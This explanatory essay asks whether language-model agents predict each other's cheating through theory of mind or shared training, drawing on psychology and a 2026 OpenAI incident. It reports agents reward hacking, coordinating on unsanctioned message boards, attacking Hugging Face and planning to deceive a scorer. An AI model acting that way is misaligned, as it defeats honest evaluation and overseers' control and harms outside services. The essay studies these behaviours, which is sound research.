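# Do language-model agents model one another? Theory of mind and shared training as explanations of how AI systems predict each other's cheating

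## What it means for one AI agent to model another

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge and goals to others and use them to predict behaviour. Psychologists have studied it in apes and children since the 1970s. More recently, researchers have asked whether large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have anything like it. The question now matters in practice because companies run these models as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own and often work alongside other agents. An agent sometimes anticipates what the others will do, including whether they will cheat, and it is not obvious how.

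In July 2026, an agent at OpenAI concluded that its security exercise had no solution by the one method its instructions allowed. It had noticed traces of other agents in a software store they all used, and it wrote in its reasoning that "other agents may solve same or related tasks". It then left a message in the store asking for ideas. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) quotes this part of the agent's reasoning in an inquiry into the hacking incident that followed. The quoted remark is only a guess about tasks. Leaving the message presupposed a little more, because it was in an unusual part of the store, where the most likely reader was another agent looking for a way around its own task.

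The agent may have reasoned that the others had tasks like its own and were trying to pass, so they would look for another route once they found the permitted one closed. Or it may have simply expected them to do whatever it was about to do itself. It was inclined to look for a way round, and nearly all the others were copies of the same model, which tend to act alike, so their similarity would have made the forecast correct. We can call the model that makes a prediction the forecaster and the model whose behaviour it predicts the target. The question is how much of a correct forecast comes from the forecaster's understanding of the target, and how much from their similarity.

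### How developers make a language model

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The model's weights are the numbers that determine these probabilities. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous collection of text and adjust the weights to raise the probability of the token that really came next. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), gives perplexity as the standard measure of success. Perplexity is the exponential of the average of −log P, where P is the probability that the model gave to the correct next token, so lower is better. A model that always gave the correct token a one in four chance would have a perplexity of 4.

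This procedure doesn't explicitly train models to represent minds, but much human writing is about people guessing at each other's beliefs and intentions, and a model that kept track of those would predict such writing better. For this reason, *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, 2025) suggests that pretraining might teach models to represent mental states. Pretraining is a plausible route to theory of mind, and it is also the stage at which models from different companies learn from much of the same material.

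Pretraining produces a program that continues text. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model produces answers, and training makes the answers that receive a high reward more likely. The reward may come from a separate model that approximates human preferences, though van Duijn and colleagues note that a stronger AI model increasingly supplies the preferences instead. For mathematics and code, where an answer is right or wrong, an automatic checker can assign a reward of +1 or −1. One common method samples several answers to a problem and rewards each according to how it compares with the others.

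A checker of this sort rewards any output that passes, so an agent can cheat, which means getting a passing score in a way that the task forbids or its designers did not intend. Researchers also call this reward hacking. Suppose a task asks for a program that sorts any list of numbers, and the scorer tests the program on ten lists. An agent that finds those lists can write a program that returns ten stored answers. The program will pass the test but fail on other lists. If this happens during training, the reward makes the agent more likely to use the trick again.

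The agent in the opening case had no honest way to pass. Its exercise came from a benchmark called ExploitGym. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to break into through the intended flaw. An agent that has such a task and refuses to give up can only cheat. A forecaster that knows an agent is in this position needs very little insight to predict cheating, which is one reason to be careful about what a correct forecast proves.

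### Instances, and how models come to resemble one another

A model by itself only produces output. To make an agent, developers wrap it in what van Duijn and colleagues call a harness, ordinary code that builds the prompts, runs the tools the model calls for and feeds back the results. This loop lets the agent act, observe the effect and adjust. An instance is one running copy of a model, and a company can run thousands of instances at once. They all have the same weights but differ in the text they have seen: their instructions, the results of their actions and any messages from other agents.

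Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents in the July incident were instances of a single unreleased research model. Some of these instances had identical tasks. Two such instances will often do the same thing, but they can diverge because the software draws each token at random from the model's probabilities, and a small early difference can grow.

Models with different weights can be alike too. Their developers pretrain them on overlapping text. Developers also train models on other models' outputs, a practice known as distillation, which passes on the older model's tendencies along with its knowledge. When a stronger model supplies the preferences used to train several weaker ones, they may all shift towards the kinds of output it rates highly. And two companies that both reward code for passing automatic tests are likely to produce models that learn similar tricks, even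 if neither has seen the other's model. A tendency that two models have in common for any of these reasons is a shared disposition.

Two instances of one model share all the dispositions they got from training, but one may have information that the other lacks. This combination has no close human parallel. An instance can therefore mispredict what its copy will do if its prediction doesn't account for text the copy hasn't read.

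### Sarah and the bananas

The term "theory of mind" comes from research on chimpanzees. Premack and Woodruff (1978) used it to mean attributing mental states, such as purposes, knowledge and beliefs, to oneself and others. They called this a theory because we can't observe mental states directly, and because we can use the states we infer to predict behaviour.

Their subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. They showed her four short videotapes of a human actor in a cage trying to reach some bananas. The bananas hung overhead, or lay outside the bars, behind a box, or behind a box loaded with cement blocks. The trainer paused each tape in its final seconds, gave Sarah two photographs, one of which showed a solution (such as the actor stepping onto a box), and left the room while she chose. She picked the solution in 21 of 24 trials. All three errors came on the problem with the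 cement blocks.

Premack and Woodruff believed that Sarah had worked out what the actor wanted and what he knew. They also took seriously a rival reading, which they called empathy, in which Sarah puts herself in the actor's place and picks what she would do there. Empathy in this sense is an older name for projection, which could also apply to the OpenAI agent. Premack and Woodruff saw that the two readings overlap, since both have Sarah grasp the actor's purpose and empathy leaves out only the inferences about his knowledge. The readings are even harder to separate if Sarah asks what she would do if she were a three-year-old child, because she then needs to know what a three-year-old knows. Premack and Woodruff doubted that anyone could tell this kind of empathy apart from theory of mind.

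They tested the simple version of empathy by changing the actor. If Sarah merely imagines herself in the cage, her choices should not depend on who is in it. They filmed the same problems with Keith, her favourite trainer, and with "Bill", whom she did not much like, and added photographs of mishaps to the photographs of solutions. She chose the good outcome eight times out of eight for Keith but only twice for Bill.

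Premack and Woodruff counted the chimpanzee Sarah's choices for Bill as evidence against empathy. The choices are weaker support for theory of mind than they first seem because, as they noted themselves, Sarah may have been choosing what she would like to happen to Bill, which would not require her to consider what he knew. They then tested directly whether she considered knowledge, with a four-year-old girl and a woman facing the same six tasks, and Sarah picked the correct photograph five times out of six for each. But they later recalled that children of four and a half can do all six tasks, so the experiment could not have shown a difference between the girl and the woman. More than twenty years later, Call (2001) found researchers still divided over whether chimpanzees attribute mental states or simply learn cues.

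### The false-belief test

Part of the problem was that Sarah and the actor mostly agreed about the facts. As Bloom and German (2000) explain, if an animal predicts that someone will look for chocolate in the basket, and the chocolate is in the basket, the animal may be attributing a belief or just going by where the chocolate is. Only a case in which the person's belief is false can distinguish the two. Wimmer and Perner (1983) based a test for children on this idea, and Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, simplified it into the version most people now know.

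There are two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes out. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child three questions:

- Where will Sally look for her marble? (The basket. This is the belief question.)
- Where is the marble really? (The box.)
- Where was the marble in the beginning? (The basket.)

The last two questions check whether the child has followed the story. A child who answers both correctly but still says that Sally will look in the box has credited Sally with knowledge that the child has and Sally lacks.

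All 61 children in the study answered the two control questions correctly. On the belief question, 23 of 27 typically developing preschoolers and 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome passed both trials, while 16 of 20 autistic children failed both. Those 16 always pointed to where the marble really was. In the second trial that was the experimenter's pocket, so a habit of pointing at the box cannot explain the result. Baron-Cohen and colleagues concluded that autistic children as a group fail to employ a theory of mind. However, Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025), in *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*, mention the objection that such tasks ask autistic people to take the perspective of people unlike themselves. If the objection is sound, some of the difficulty comes from how much the forecaster differs from the target.

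*Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?* reports that three-year-olds also usually fail false belief tasks, a result found in hundreds of replications. In that study, young children passed as often as older ones once the task no longer required them to overcome the "curse of knowledge", the tendency to assume that others know what we know.

A child can also pass the false-belief test without any idea of what Sally believes. The child might reason that Sally did not see the move, so she does not know where the marble is, so she will look in the wrong place. With only two hiding places, that means the basket. Researchers came to suspect this shortcut because of an easier control task, in which Sally watches the marble move and so holds a true belief. Children start to fail this task at about age four, just when they start to pass the false-belief test, and they recover only at around eight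 to ten. Schidelko and Rakoczy tested 165 children aged four to seven and found that the failures disappeared when they changed the features that make the control question confusing. The children succeeded even in conditions where the shortcut should still have given the wrong answer, which favours real reasoning about beliefs, at least in children. Showing this required a variant of the task on which the shortcut and the belief give different answers.

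The test carries over to agents with little change. Suppose two instances of one model are working on the same exercise, and both believe that the scorer will read the full record of their work. The first then discovers that the scorer checks only the final answer, and is asked what the second will do. If it keeps track of what the second has seen, it will predict that the second will go on disguising how it got the answer. If it instead projects its own knowledge onto the second, it will predict that the second will hand in a stolen answer without disguising the source. That prediction is wrong even though the two instances have identical weights.

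### Why the answer matters

A forecaster that only projects should predict its own copies well and other models badly. If it rarely cheats, it would expect honesty from a model that often does, and vice versa. This is a practical worry wherever people use one model to check another. Wijk and colleagues had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, to read most of the transcripts. They found that it often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing, and they feared that its summaries were too charitable. Projection would produce this sort of error, though the error could have another cause.

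Similarity alone can also cause harm. Copies of a model that tend to look in the same place can find one another there and start working together before any of them has represented another's beliefs.

A forecaster that tracks beliefs and goals can also adapt to a partner that knows less than it does, or cooperate with a model that another company trained differently. It can deceive more precisely too, because it can work out which evidence would give a monitor a false belief. Nguyen weighs the benefits, such as better simulations of human behaviour for social science, against the danger that agents will exploit one another, escalate conflicts or collude, and cites experiments in which agents hid information in their messages to collude under supervision. Aoshima and Akiyama (2025) argue in *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* that safety testing should measure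 theory of mind for this reason. Reading comprehension had improved more than theory of mind across the open-weight models they examined, though models have advanced a great deal since.

The two explanations also call for different precautions. If agents anticipate each other's cheating because they are alike, an operator could weaken the effect by mixing models that really differ. Mixing would help much less if the agents work out what the others know and want. The operator would then have to limit what the agents can find out about one another.

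## Four explanations of a correct forecast

The agent described earlier found the scorer's ten test lists and could pass its sorting task by storing ten answers. A forecaster estimating the probability that this agent, its target, will cheat could arrive at a figure in four main ways. The numbers used here are invented.

A base-rate forecast uses only general knowledge. The forecaster has read that agents that find the test lists use them about 70% of the time, so it answers 70%, whichever agent it is forecasting.

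In projection, the forecaster estimates what it would do itself, given the lists. It would cheat eight times out of ten, so it forecasts 80%.

Behavioural extrapolation relies on the target's record. If the target cheated on nine of its last ten tasks, the forecaster gives a 90% chance that it will cheat on the next one, without using any explanation of why it cheated.

In mental-state attribution, the predictor considers why the target would cheat. It reasons that the target wants to pass, knows where the lists are, and believes that the scorer looks only at the program's output. An agent in that state will very probably cheat, so the prediction is again about 90%.

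If the target cheats, all four forecasts look good. They come apart when something about the case changes:

| Change to the case | Base rate | Projection | Extrapolation | Mental states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Further training cuts the forecaster's own cheating to 10% | 70% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| The target is a different model, which cheated on one of its last ten tasks | 70% | 80% | 10% | 10% |
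| The target has read an outdated notice that new lists will replace the old ones | 70% | 80% | 90% | 10% |

In the third case, the mental-state forecaster takes the new target's honest record as a sign that the target wants to follow its instructions. The last case is a false-belief test, like the one with Sally and her marble. The forecaster knows that the notice is out of date and that stored answers would still work. The target doesn't know this, so it will write a real sorting program. Only a forecaster that separates the target's beliefs from its own will predict that.

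The explanations are harder to tell apart in practice. If the target's record includes earlier tasks on which it read such a notice and then worked honestly, a forecaster can get the last row right just by counting cases. A base rate can also be quite specific, such as the rate at which agents cheat on tasks that have no honest solution. And a forecaster might reach 10% by imagining itself having read the notice, which is a more careful kind of projection, though philosophers disagree about what to call it.

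### Being alike and projecting

Projection is easily confused with a shared disposition, which is a similarity between two models that can make a forecast come true. Projection is a way of making the forecast, and a model can use it even when it has little in common with the model it is predicting.

A forecaster can share a disposition with its target without projecting. For example, it may be a copy of the target but answer 90% because it read the target's log and counted nine cheats in ten tasks. Projection can also occur without a shared disposition, as when a model that rarely cheats wrongly expects the same of a model that often does.

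Projection can fail even between copies, because it depends on the forecaster knowing what it would do itself. A model may expect that it would stop and report the problem if given an unsolvable task, but cheat when it is actually given one. Its forecast for its copy will then be wrong, even though the two behave identically. Measuring how similar two models are therefore shows how well projection could work between them, but not whether either of them projects.

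### The identification problem

A simple equation makes the difficulty exact. Give the forecaster many kinds of task. For each kind, record its forecast, how often it cheats on such tasks itself, and how often the target does. Then fit

forecast = a + b × (own cheating rate) + c × (target's cheating rate).

Here b is how many points the forecast rises when the forecaster's own rate rises by one point and the target's rate stays the same, and c is the corresponding number for the target's rate. A forecaster that gives one base rate for everything has b = 0 and c = 0, so its forecast is always a. A forecaster that knows its own habits and only projects them onto the target has b near 1 and c = 0. One that tracks the target perfectly has b = 0 and c = 1. Extrapolation and mental-state attribution both raise c, so the equation cannot distinguish them.

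Now suppose the forecaster predicts the behavior of its own copy. It cheats on 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of its attempts at four kinds of task, and it forecasts rates of 18%, 34%, 50% and 66% for the copy. The copy's actual cheating rates are the same as the forecaster's, so the equation reduces to forecast = a + (b + c) × rate, which fits perfectly with a = 10 and b + c = 0.8. But b could be 0.8 and c zero, or the reverse, or each could be 0.4. Statisticians call this a failure of identification. More forecasts about copies would give a more precise estimate of b + c, but they could not separate b from c.

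A target with different habits breaks the tie. Suppose that it cheats on 50%, 10%, 70% and 30% of attempts at the same four kinds of task. The three versions of the forecaster, which were indistinguishable before, now give different forecasts:

| Task | Forecaster's own rate | New target's rate | Forecast if b = 0.8, c = 0 | Forecast if b = 0, c = 0.8 | Forecast if b = c = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
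| A | 10% | 50% | 18% | 50% | 34% |
| B | 30% | 10% | 34% | 18% | 26% |
| C | 50% | 70% | 50% | 66% | 58% |
| D | 70% | 30% | 66% | 34% | 50% |

Most pairs of models fall between these extremes, since models from different companies often cheat on the same tasks. The more strongly the two rates are correlated, the less precise the estimates of b and c. At a correlation of 0.9, the standard errors are about 2.3 times what they would be if the rates were uncorrelated, and at 0.99 they are about 7 times as large.

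Base rates can also make the fit misleading. Suppose every model cheats more on unsolvable tasks, and the forecaster knows this but knows nothing about itself or the target. Its forecasts will still rise and fall with both its own cheating rate and the target's, so the fit will give positive values for b and c. The equation therefore needs another term for how often models in general cheat on each kind of task. Experimenters can do more by choosing targets whose habits differ from the forecaster's, or by retraining the forecaster to change its own habits.

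### Projection in people

Human research on projection began with cheating. In 1931 Katz and Allport reported that the more a student admitted to cheating, the more cheating he expected of other students. Ross, Greene and House (1977) named the general tendency in *The "False Consensus Effect"*. They claimed that people who do something give higher estimates of how common it is than people who don't, though they need not think that most people do it.

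They first gave 320 Stanford undergraduates one of four short stories that ended in a choice, such as whether to pay a speeding fine or contest it in court. Averaged over the stories, students who preferred the first option estimated that 65.7% of their peers would choose it, while those who preferred the other option estimated that 48.5% would.

In the last of their studies, 80 students had to make a real choice about whether to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". The 48 who agreed thought, on average, that 62.2% of students would agree, while the 32 who refused thought 33.0% would. The students also drew stronger conclusions about the personalities of people who chose differently from them. A forecaster with this habit would treat another agent's cheating as a normal response to the task if the forecaster would have cheated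 too, and as a sign of the other agent's character if not.

Ross and colleagues considered the gap between the two groups' estimates a bias. Dawes objected in 1989 that such a gap can be rational. He restated the argument in *A message from psychologists to economists* (1999), where he imagines two people who each draw one chip from a bag of red and blue chips. One draws blue and the other red. They should give different estimates of the share of blue chips because they have different evidence. If one draw should not change an estimate, neither should the next, and people would learn nothing from a sample of 100,000. A person's own choice is also a sample of one, so people who choose differently can rationally give different estimates of what others will choose.

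The same reasoning applies to cheating. Let p be the share of agents in some group that cheat, and suppose that a forecaster from the group considers every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely. It then expects a cheating rate of 1/2. If the forecaster itself cheats, an event with probability p, Bayes' rule changes the probability density from 1 to 2p (the 2 keeps the total at 1). The new expected rate is the integral of p × 2p from 0 to 1, which is 2/3. If the forecaster had not cheated, the expected rate would have been 1/3.

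This is a case of Laplace's rule of succession, by which k cheats in n observations give an expected rate of (k + 1)/(n + 2). The step to 2/3 depends on the starting assumption. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* also gives a version for the Jeffreys prior, another common starting assumption, which puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1. With that prior, one cheat raises the expected rate to 3/4. Earlier observations make the step much smaller. A forecaster that has watched 100 agents, 30 of which cheated, should move only from 30.4% to 31.1% after it cheats too.

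With a uniform prior, the estimates of rational people who made opposite choices should differ by 33 points. The gap in the sandwich-board study was 29 points. Students surely knew something about other students beforehand, which should have narrowed the gap, but the gap alone doesn't show that anyone reasoned badly.

Critics replied that a person is not a random draw from the population. Dawes asked why your own choice should be weaker evidence about Stanford students than the previous participant's. The objection does not apply to two instances of one model with the same prompt, because the software draws both their actions from the same probabilities. When the forecaster predicts a model with different training, its own behaviour is weaker evidence, and a rational forecaster would give it less weight.

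The false consensus effect is a bias only if people give their own choice more weight than someone else's. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, found that they do. In one experiment, 122 students said whether they agreed with each of 40 statements from a personality test, then estimated how many adults would agree. They overestimated agreement more for the statements they endorsed, even when the experimenters had explained the bias and showed them the true figure after each estimate. In another experiment, the bias persisted even when participants learned that 20 randomly chosen people had all given the same answer.

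Engelmann and Strobel (2004), in *The False Consensus Effect*, found more mixed results when money was at stake. Students in groups of four decided whether to play a lottery, then guessed how many of twelve others had chosen to play. When the screen showed how many in their group had chosen the lottery, they gave their own choice less weight than the others'. When they had to work the number out from their winnings, their guesses leaned towards their own choice. Engelmann and Strobel attribute this to a failure to process information rather than to self-centredness. If AI forecasters are similar, the same model might project its own behaviour onto the target when the target's record is somewhere in a long log, but stop when it is given the record directly.

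*People will agree what I think* (Choi, Hong and Kim, 2024), an early test on language models, gave the four Stanford stories to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, LLaMA 2 and Mixtral. Each model showed the effect on three of the four stories, in general more weakly than people do. But when the models had a free choice, they nearly always picked the same option, which left no group that had picked the other option for comparison. The experimenters therefore told each model which option it had chosen. This means the main result concerns how a model uses a choice attributed to it, which may be quite different from how it uses its own dispositions.

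### Does using oneself as a model count?

Even rational projection may not amount to understanding another mind. Philosophers have argued over a closely related question since 1986, when Robert Gordon and Jane Heal independently proposed what became simulation theory, which Alvin Goldman also defended early on. *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the process. To predict what you will do, I run my own decision-making "off-line", which means I don't act on the result. I feed in pretend beliefs and desires where yours differ from mine, and take the resulting decision as my forecast. By default I make no adjustments, and often none are needed. If a tornado is heading for both of us and we have both heard the siren, I can predict you well enough by deciding what to do myself.

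Their opponents, among them Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman, hold a view called theory-theory, in which people rely on knowledge of general principles about minds. One such principle is that someone who wants to avoid an outcome, and believes that only one action will prevent it, will probably take that action. Simulation theorists answer that our own thinking already follows such principles, so storing a second copy to predict other people would be wasteful. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols objected that a simulation should work whatever the simulator knows about psychology, yet people who lack certain psychological facts sometimes mispredict others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the force of this objection as unclear because the experiments behind it have problems. Many writers now combine the two views. Heal, for example, reserves simulation mainly for states with rational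 links between them, such as beliefs, desires and actions.

AI copies can make simulation unusually literal. *Think Twice*, a 2023 paper that applies simulation theory to language models, recounts an idea that Gordon took from the philosopher Gareth Evans. To find out whether I believe that it is raining, I check whether it is raining rather than looking inside myself. To find out what you believe, I should therefore imagine being you and look at the world from there. *Think Twice* tries to get models to do something similar. An agent that can start a fresh copy of itself could go further and give the copy exactly the text that the target has read. Apart from the randomness in drawing tokens, running the copy would be as good as watching the target. The agent would get the case of the outdated notice right without any general knowledge about minds.

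Whether an AI system "has theory of mind" therefore depends partly on which side one takes. Suppose a forecaster correctly predicts that its copy will use the test lists, because it would use them too. A theory-theorist would say that the forecaster used no theory. For Goldman, the answer would depend on whether the forecaster recognises its own state as, say, a desire to pass, and ascribes that desire to the copy. Gordon thinks that simulation can work without concepts such as desire, though he too would not call it "mindreading" if that means applying those concepts. For predicting cheating, it matters more whether the forecaster adjusts for what the target knows. Without that adjustment, simulation is just projection and gives the wrong prediction in the last row of the first table.

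### Formal definitions

Researchers have recently tried to make the term precise enough for machines. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, start from what people do. A person sees someone's actions A and infers mental states M by some computation f. A language model sees the same actions and infers M′ by a computation f′. The statement that the model has theory of mind can then mean three things, each stronger than the last:

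- The model gives the same answers as people (M′ = M).
- It also reaches them by the same computation (f′ = f).
- That computation is also theory-like: it contains a model of how mental states cause actions, and runs it backwards from the actions to the states.

Hu and colleagues compare this with multiplication, where a lookup table can give the right products without multiplying anything. They list simulation among the computations that people might use. If people do simulate, a model that also simulates could meet the second condition and fail the third. All three conditions take human performance as the standard, which is awkward here. A model that predicted its own copies far better than any person could would fail even the weakest condition, because its answers would not match people's. *Position* (2024) also requires a model to act well on its predictions.

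*A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) defines machine theory of mind without reference to humans, as the problem of learning a function that takes an agent and its environment and returns a model of that agent. The model takes an environment and returns "insights" about the agent, which may be its intention, its emotional state or its most likely next decision. Read literally, this definition covers all four ways of predicting cheating. For example, behavioural extrapolation returns a likely decision, and a base-rate forecast is a function that returns the same model for every agent.

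Cuzzolin lists principles that help narrow down the explanations. An observer with no evidence about another agent should begin with projection, using its own thinking to simulate the other, at least if the two seem similar enough. It should then go beyond this projection by forming hypotheses about the other's mental states, looking for evidence that would decide between them, and continuing to update.

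The most demanding proposal comes from Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026), in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*. They distinguish a theory of mind from the model of a particular situation that someone builds with it, just as Newton's mechanics is distinct from a diagram of the forces on one bridge. They formalise the theory as a small programming language whose basic terms include "knows", "wants" and "thinks". A person reasons about a situation by writing a program in that language. The terms combine freely, so one language can describe any number of agents and any depth of nesting, as in "Alice knows that Bob wants...". Changing the language gives a different theory, such as that of a three-year-old who cannot represent false beliefs. Chandra and colleagues hope to compare children, apes and AI systems by comparing their languages.

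By this standard, a correct forecast about one target is evidence of at most one program. Suppose the forecaster handles the outdated notice correctly, and we then add a third agent that may have told the target that the notice is wrong. A forecaster with the full language can write a program for this new case from the same few terms, while one that had only learned how agents respond to notices would have to learn the new case from scratch.

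## Reports of agents acting on expectations about other agents

Two incidents in 2026 left detailed records of agents acting on what they expected of one another. In the first, OpenAI intended its agents to work alone. In the second, Google DeepMind was studying how agents collaborate and did not plan for them to cheat. Neither case had a control group, so we can only ask of each action which of the four explanations would have produced it.

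### The message board at OpenAI

On 7 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym tasks, each in its own sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. By 13 July about 1,200 of them had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through the software store, mostly about ways to cheat. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly because they hoped to learn how the exercise would score them. Wijk and colleagues reconstructed these events from the messages and from about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts.

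The agent described earlier, which guessed that others had the same or related tasks, founded the main message board. Its guess was right, but base rates would have been enough to make it, without knowledge of any particular agent. The founder could see that many others were fetching packages from the same store at the same time, and agents that a company runs side by side are often taking the same test.

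When the founder asked for help, it also assumed that somebody might read the message, understand it and answer, perhaps because it would have answered such a message itself. But it didn't need to think a reply was likely. If a message takes a minute to write and a good reply would save 500 minutes, posting is worthwhile whenever the probability of such a reply is above 0.2%. An agent with an impossible task had almost nothing to lose, so we can infer little from its decision to post about how confident it was.

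The founder may also have acted partly from habit. Other agents had started a separate board about five hours earlier by a different method, and the founder did not know about it. OpenAI has said that its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and several of its researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models generally tended to improvise them. If leaving messages had helped agents pass during training, later agents would tend to leave messages whether or not they had thought about who would read them. The founder did write about other agents before it posted, so it had some expectation about them, but that may not have been why it posted.

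Wijk and colleagues mostly studied transcripts that a search had selected because the agents in them had used the board. This set probably leaves out agents that left messages where no other agent looked, and agents that noticed the others but ignored them. Tens of thousands of agents ran and only about 1,200 took part, so the successful guesses could be a small share of all the guesses that agents made.

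### Copies reading copies

The founder's first message consisted of a call for help, the name of its task, two words about the obstacle and a request for ideas. The message seemed to Wijk and colleagues like one that other agents would struggle to understand without more context, but agents often seemed to understand such messages immediately. The researchers tentatively suggest that the agents already shared the context because they were the same or similar models working on the same or similar tasks.

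If the reader understood the message because it had worked on the same task as the writer, a human specialist who had spent a day on the same program would have understood it too. If the reader understood it because the two were similar models, the reader may have worked out what it would have meant by those words and assumed that the writer meant the same, which is a form of projection. Showing the messages to an unrelated model that had attempted the same tasks would help distinguish these explanations. The incident doesn't provide this comparison, because the only other model the investigators identified on the board, GPT-5.6 Sol, also came from OpenAI.

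Similarity may also explain why agents invented mailboxes twice. On the evening of 9 July, one agent created a directory for messages addressed to it, because the main listing had grown too long to read comfortably. It announced the mailbox to the board, but no agent ever used it. About five hours later, agent 23619E had the same problem and came up with the same solution, apparently without having seen the first attempt. A shared disposition would be expected to produce this result, but the agents also had the same problem and the same tools, and mailboxes are a very familiar idea in computing. Neither explanation requires one agent to have predicted the other.

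A few minutes after announcing its own mailbox, 23619E tried to answer 23619B, an agent working on the same task, by putting a message in 23619B's mailbox. 23619B had no mailbox, since the idea was only minutes old. 23619E noticed this and posted its reply in the usual place. The slip looks like the mistake that young children make about Sally, because 23619E acted as if 23619B already knew about an idea that 23619E had only just had. However, 23619E may have tried the address simply because there was no harm in trying. Other agents did later set up mailboxes, in at least one case because an agent looked at an existing one and decided to copy it, which is ordinary imitation.

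The founder of the board made a bigger mistake of the same sort. When other agents' messages began to appear, it concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time, apparently without realising that its own message had given many of them the idea. Projection would produce this error, because the founder had discovered messaging by itself and could have assumed that the others had too. If it had kept track of what the others had seen, it would have remembered that its own message was in the directory they were looking at.

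The founder's conclusion was still plausible. Agents had independently invented a message board a few hours before, and they would soon independently invent mailboxes. Anyone who knew that copies of a model tend to have the same ideas might have reached the same conclusion. So the founder lost track of what the others had seen, but we can't tell whether it then relied on projection or on a base rate.

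### Appeals, warnings and deadlines

Agents sometimes took account of differences between themselves and others. To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent has to hand in a "flag", a piece of data meant to prove that it broke into the program. Within hours, agents on the board had found a way to work out any task's flag without breaking in. But they believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had seen the flag too early, which they called "poisoned".

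Poisoned and unpoisoned agents faced different risks, and the messages they received reflected this. Agents sometimes warned newcomers not to look at their flags. When one agent mentioned that it had not yet seen its flag and asked about a risky technique, the agent that had developed the technique advised it to wait, since a failed attempt might poison it. This advice depended on what the recipient had seen, so a forecaster that projected its own situation onto others without adjustment would not have given it. But the recipient had stated its condition in its message, and the whole board used the label "poisoned". An agent could have learned the rule that unpoisoned agents should be careful without considering what they believed.

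Some of the board's experiments would almost certainly ruin the task of whichever agent ran them, so a coordinating agent appointed recruiters, which looked for volunteers among agents with little of their computing budget left. One volunteer, KAM1196A, promised to run such an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its word, arguing that KAM1196A was already poisoned and so had no score to lose, while the result would help hundreds of others.

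This argument would not have worked on an agent that still had a good chance of passing. The argument combines a goal (passing), a fact about KAM1196A that affected its chances, and a concern for other agents. KAM1196A weighed much the same things in its own reasoning. It was reluctant to waste its remaining budget, but thought that fairness and the value of the result to others favoured going ahead, and decided to honour the promise. Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that it ran the experiment.

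A recruiter could not use a base rate to choose which argument to use on which agent. KAM1196A's record helped, since the recruiter reminded it of its promise, but most of the message consists of reasons. Mental-state attribution would explain these reasons well, and so would the careful kind of projection, in which the recruiter asks what would persuade it if it were poisoned itself. Both agents were probably copies of the same model, so projection would have given a good answer.

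It is also unclear whether the careful argument mattered. KAM1196A had first agreed to volunteer because it thought it should "obey collective", which suggests that an order might have been enough. Another poisoned agent still had a very large budget and hesitated to give it up. It agreed after the others told it to sacrifice itself, reasoning that its prospects might already be close to zero.

At other times agents showed little sign of thinking about their readers. Agents on the board had a custom of announcing risky steps so that others could veto them. One agent announced a step with fairly high stakes, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody did. No other agent was likely to see the message and reply in that time. Either the agent failed to consider when the others would next read the board, or it did not care whether they could object and posted the announcement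 only to follow the custom. Only the first would be a forecasting error, though neither would suggest that the agent modeled the others well.

A different team handled the same custom much better. The team had put one agent, B, in sole charge of a file, and the file disappeared while B was not responding. A teammate, D, had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only B could write to that location. D looked up how an earlier agent had dealt with a similar silence, announced a countdown as that agent had done, and restored the file when nobody vetoed this. B later returned and thanked D. D seems to have relied on precedent to predict that the others would accept the restoration, so behavioural extrapolation explains the prediction.

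This uneven record fits a remark by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Anthropic said that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they have to treat one another as lasting peers with their own goals.

Some agents expected others to act in ways they would not have welcomed. One considered keeping a method to itself until it had got what it wanted, because posting the method might attract many other agents and get the weakness fixed. Hundreds of agents had already rushed to use earlier discoveries, so it had plenty of examples to extrapolate from. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another, agents began to worry about deliberate impersonation, and at least 19 of them published keys for signing their messages. An agent with no intention of forging messages would not develop this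 worry just by assuming that others would act as it would. But it could have inferred the risk from the accident, or from general knowledge that people forge messages on boards that don't check identities.

### A scorer that did not exist

The agents' most elaborate expectations concerned the scorer. They had concluded from the ExploitGym paper that an AI model would read their transcripts, look for the first appearance of the flag and decide whether they had obtained it properly. They planned around what this model would notice and infer. One agent wrote about finding a way to "make scorer believe" that its solution was legitimate. Taken at face value, the agent was attributing mental states to the scorer in the strict sense and aiming to give it a false belief.

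OpenAI had not implemented this check, so an agent that had just submitted the flag would have passed. The agents put days of work into deceiving a reader that did not exist, and the experiments they ran to find out how the scoring worked did not reveal their mistake. This shows that an agent can attribute beliefs to something and still predict it incorrectly.

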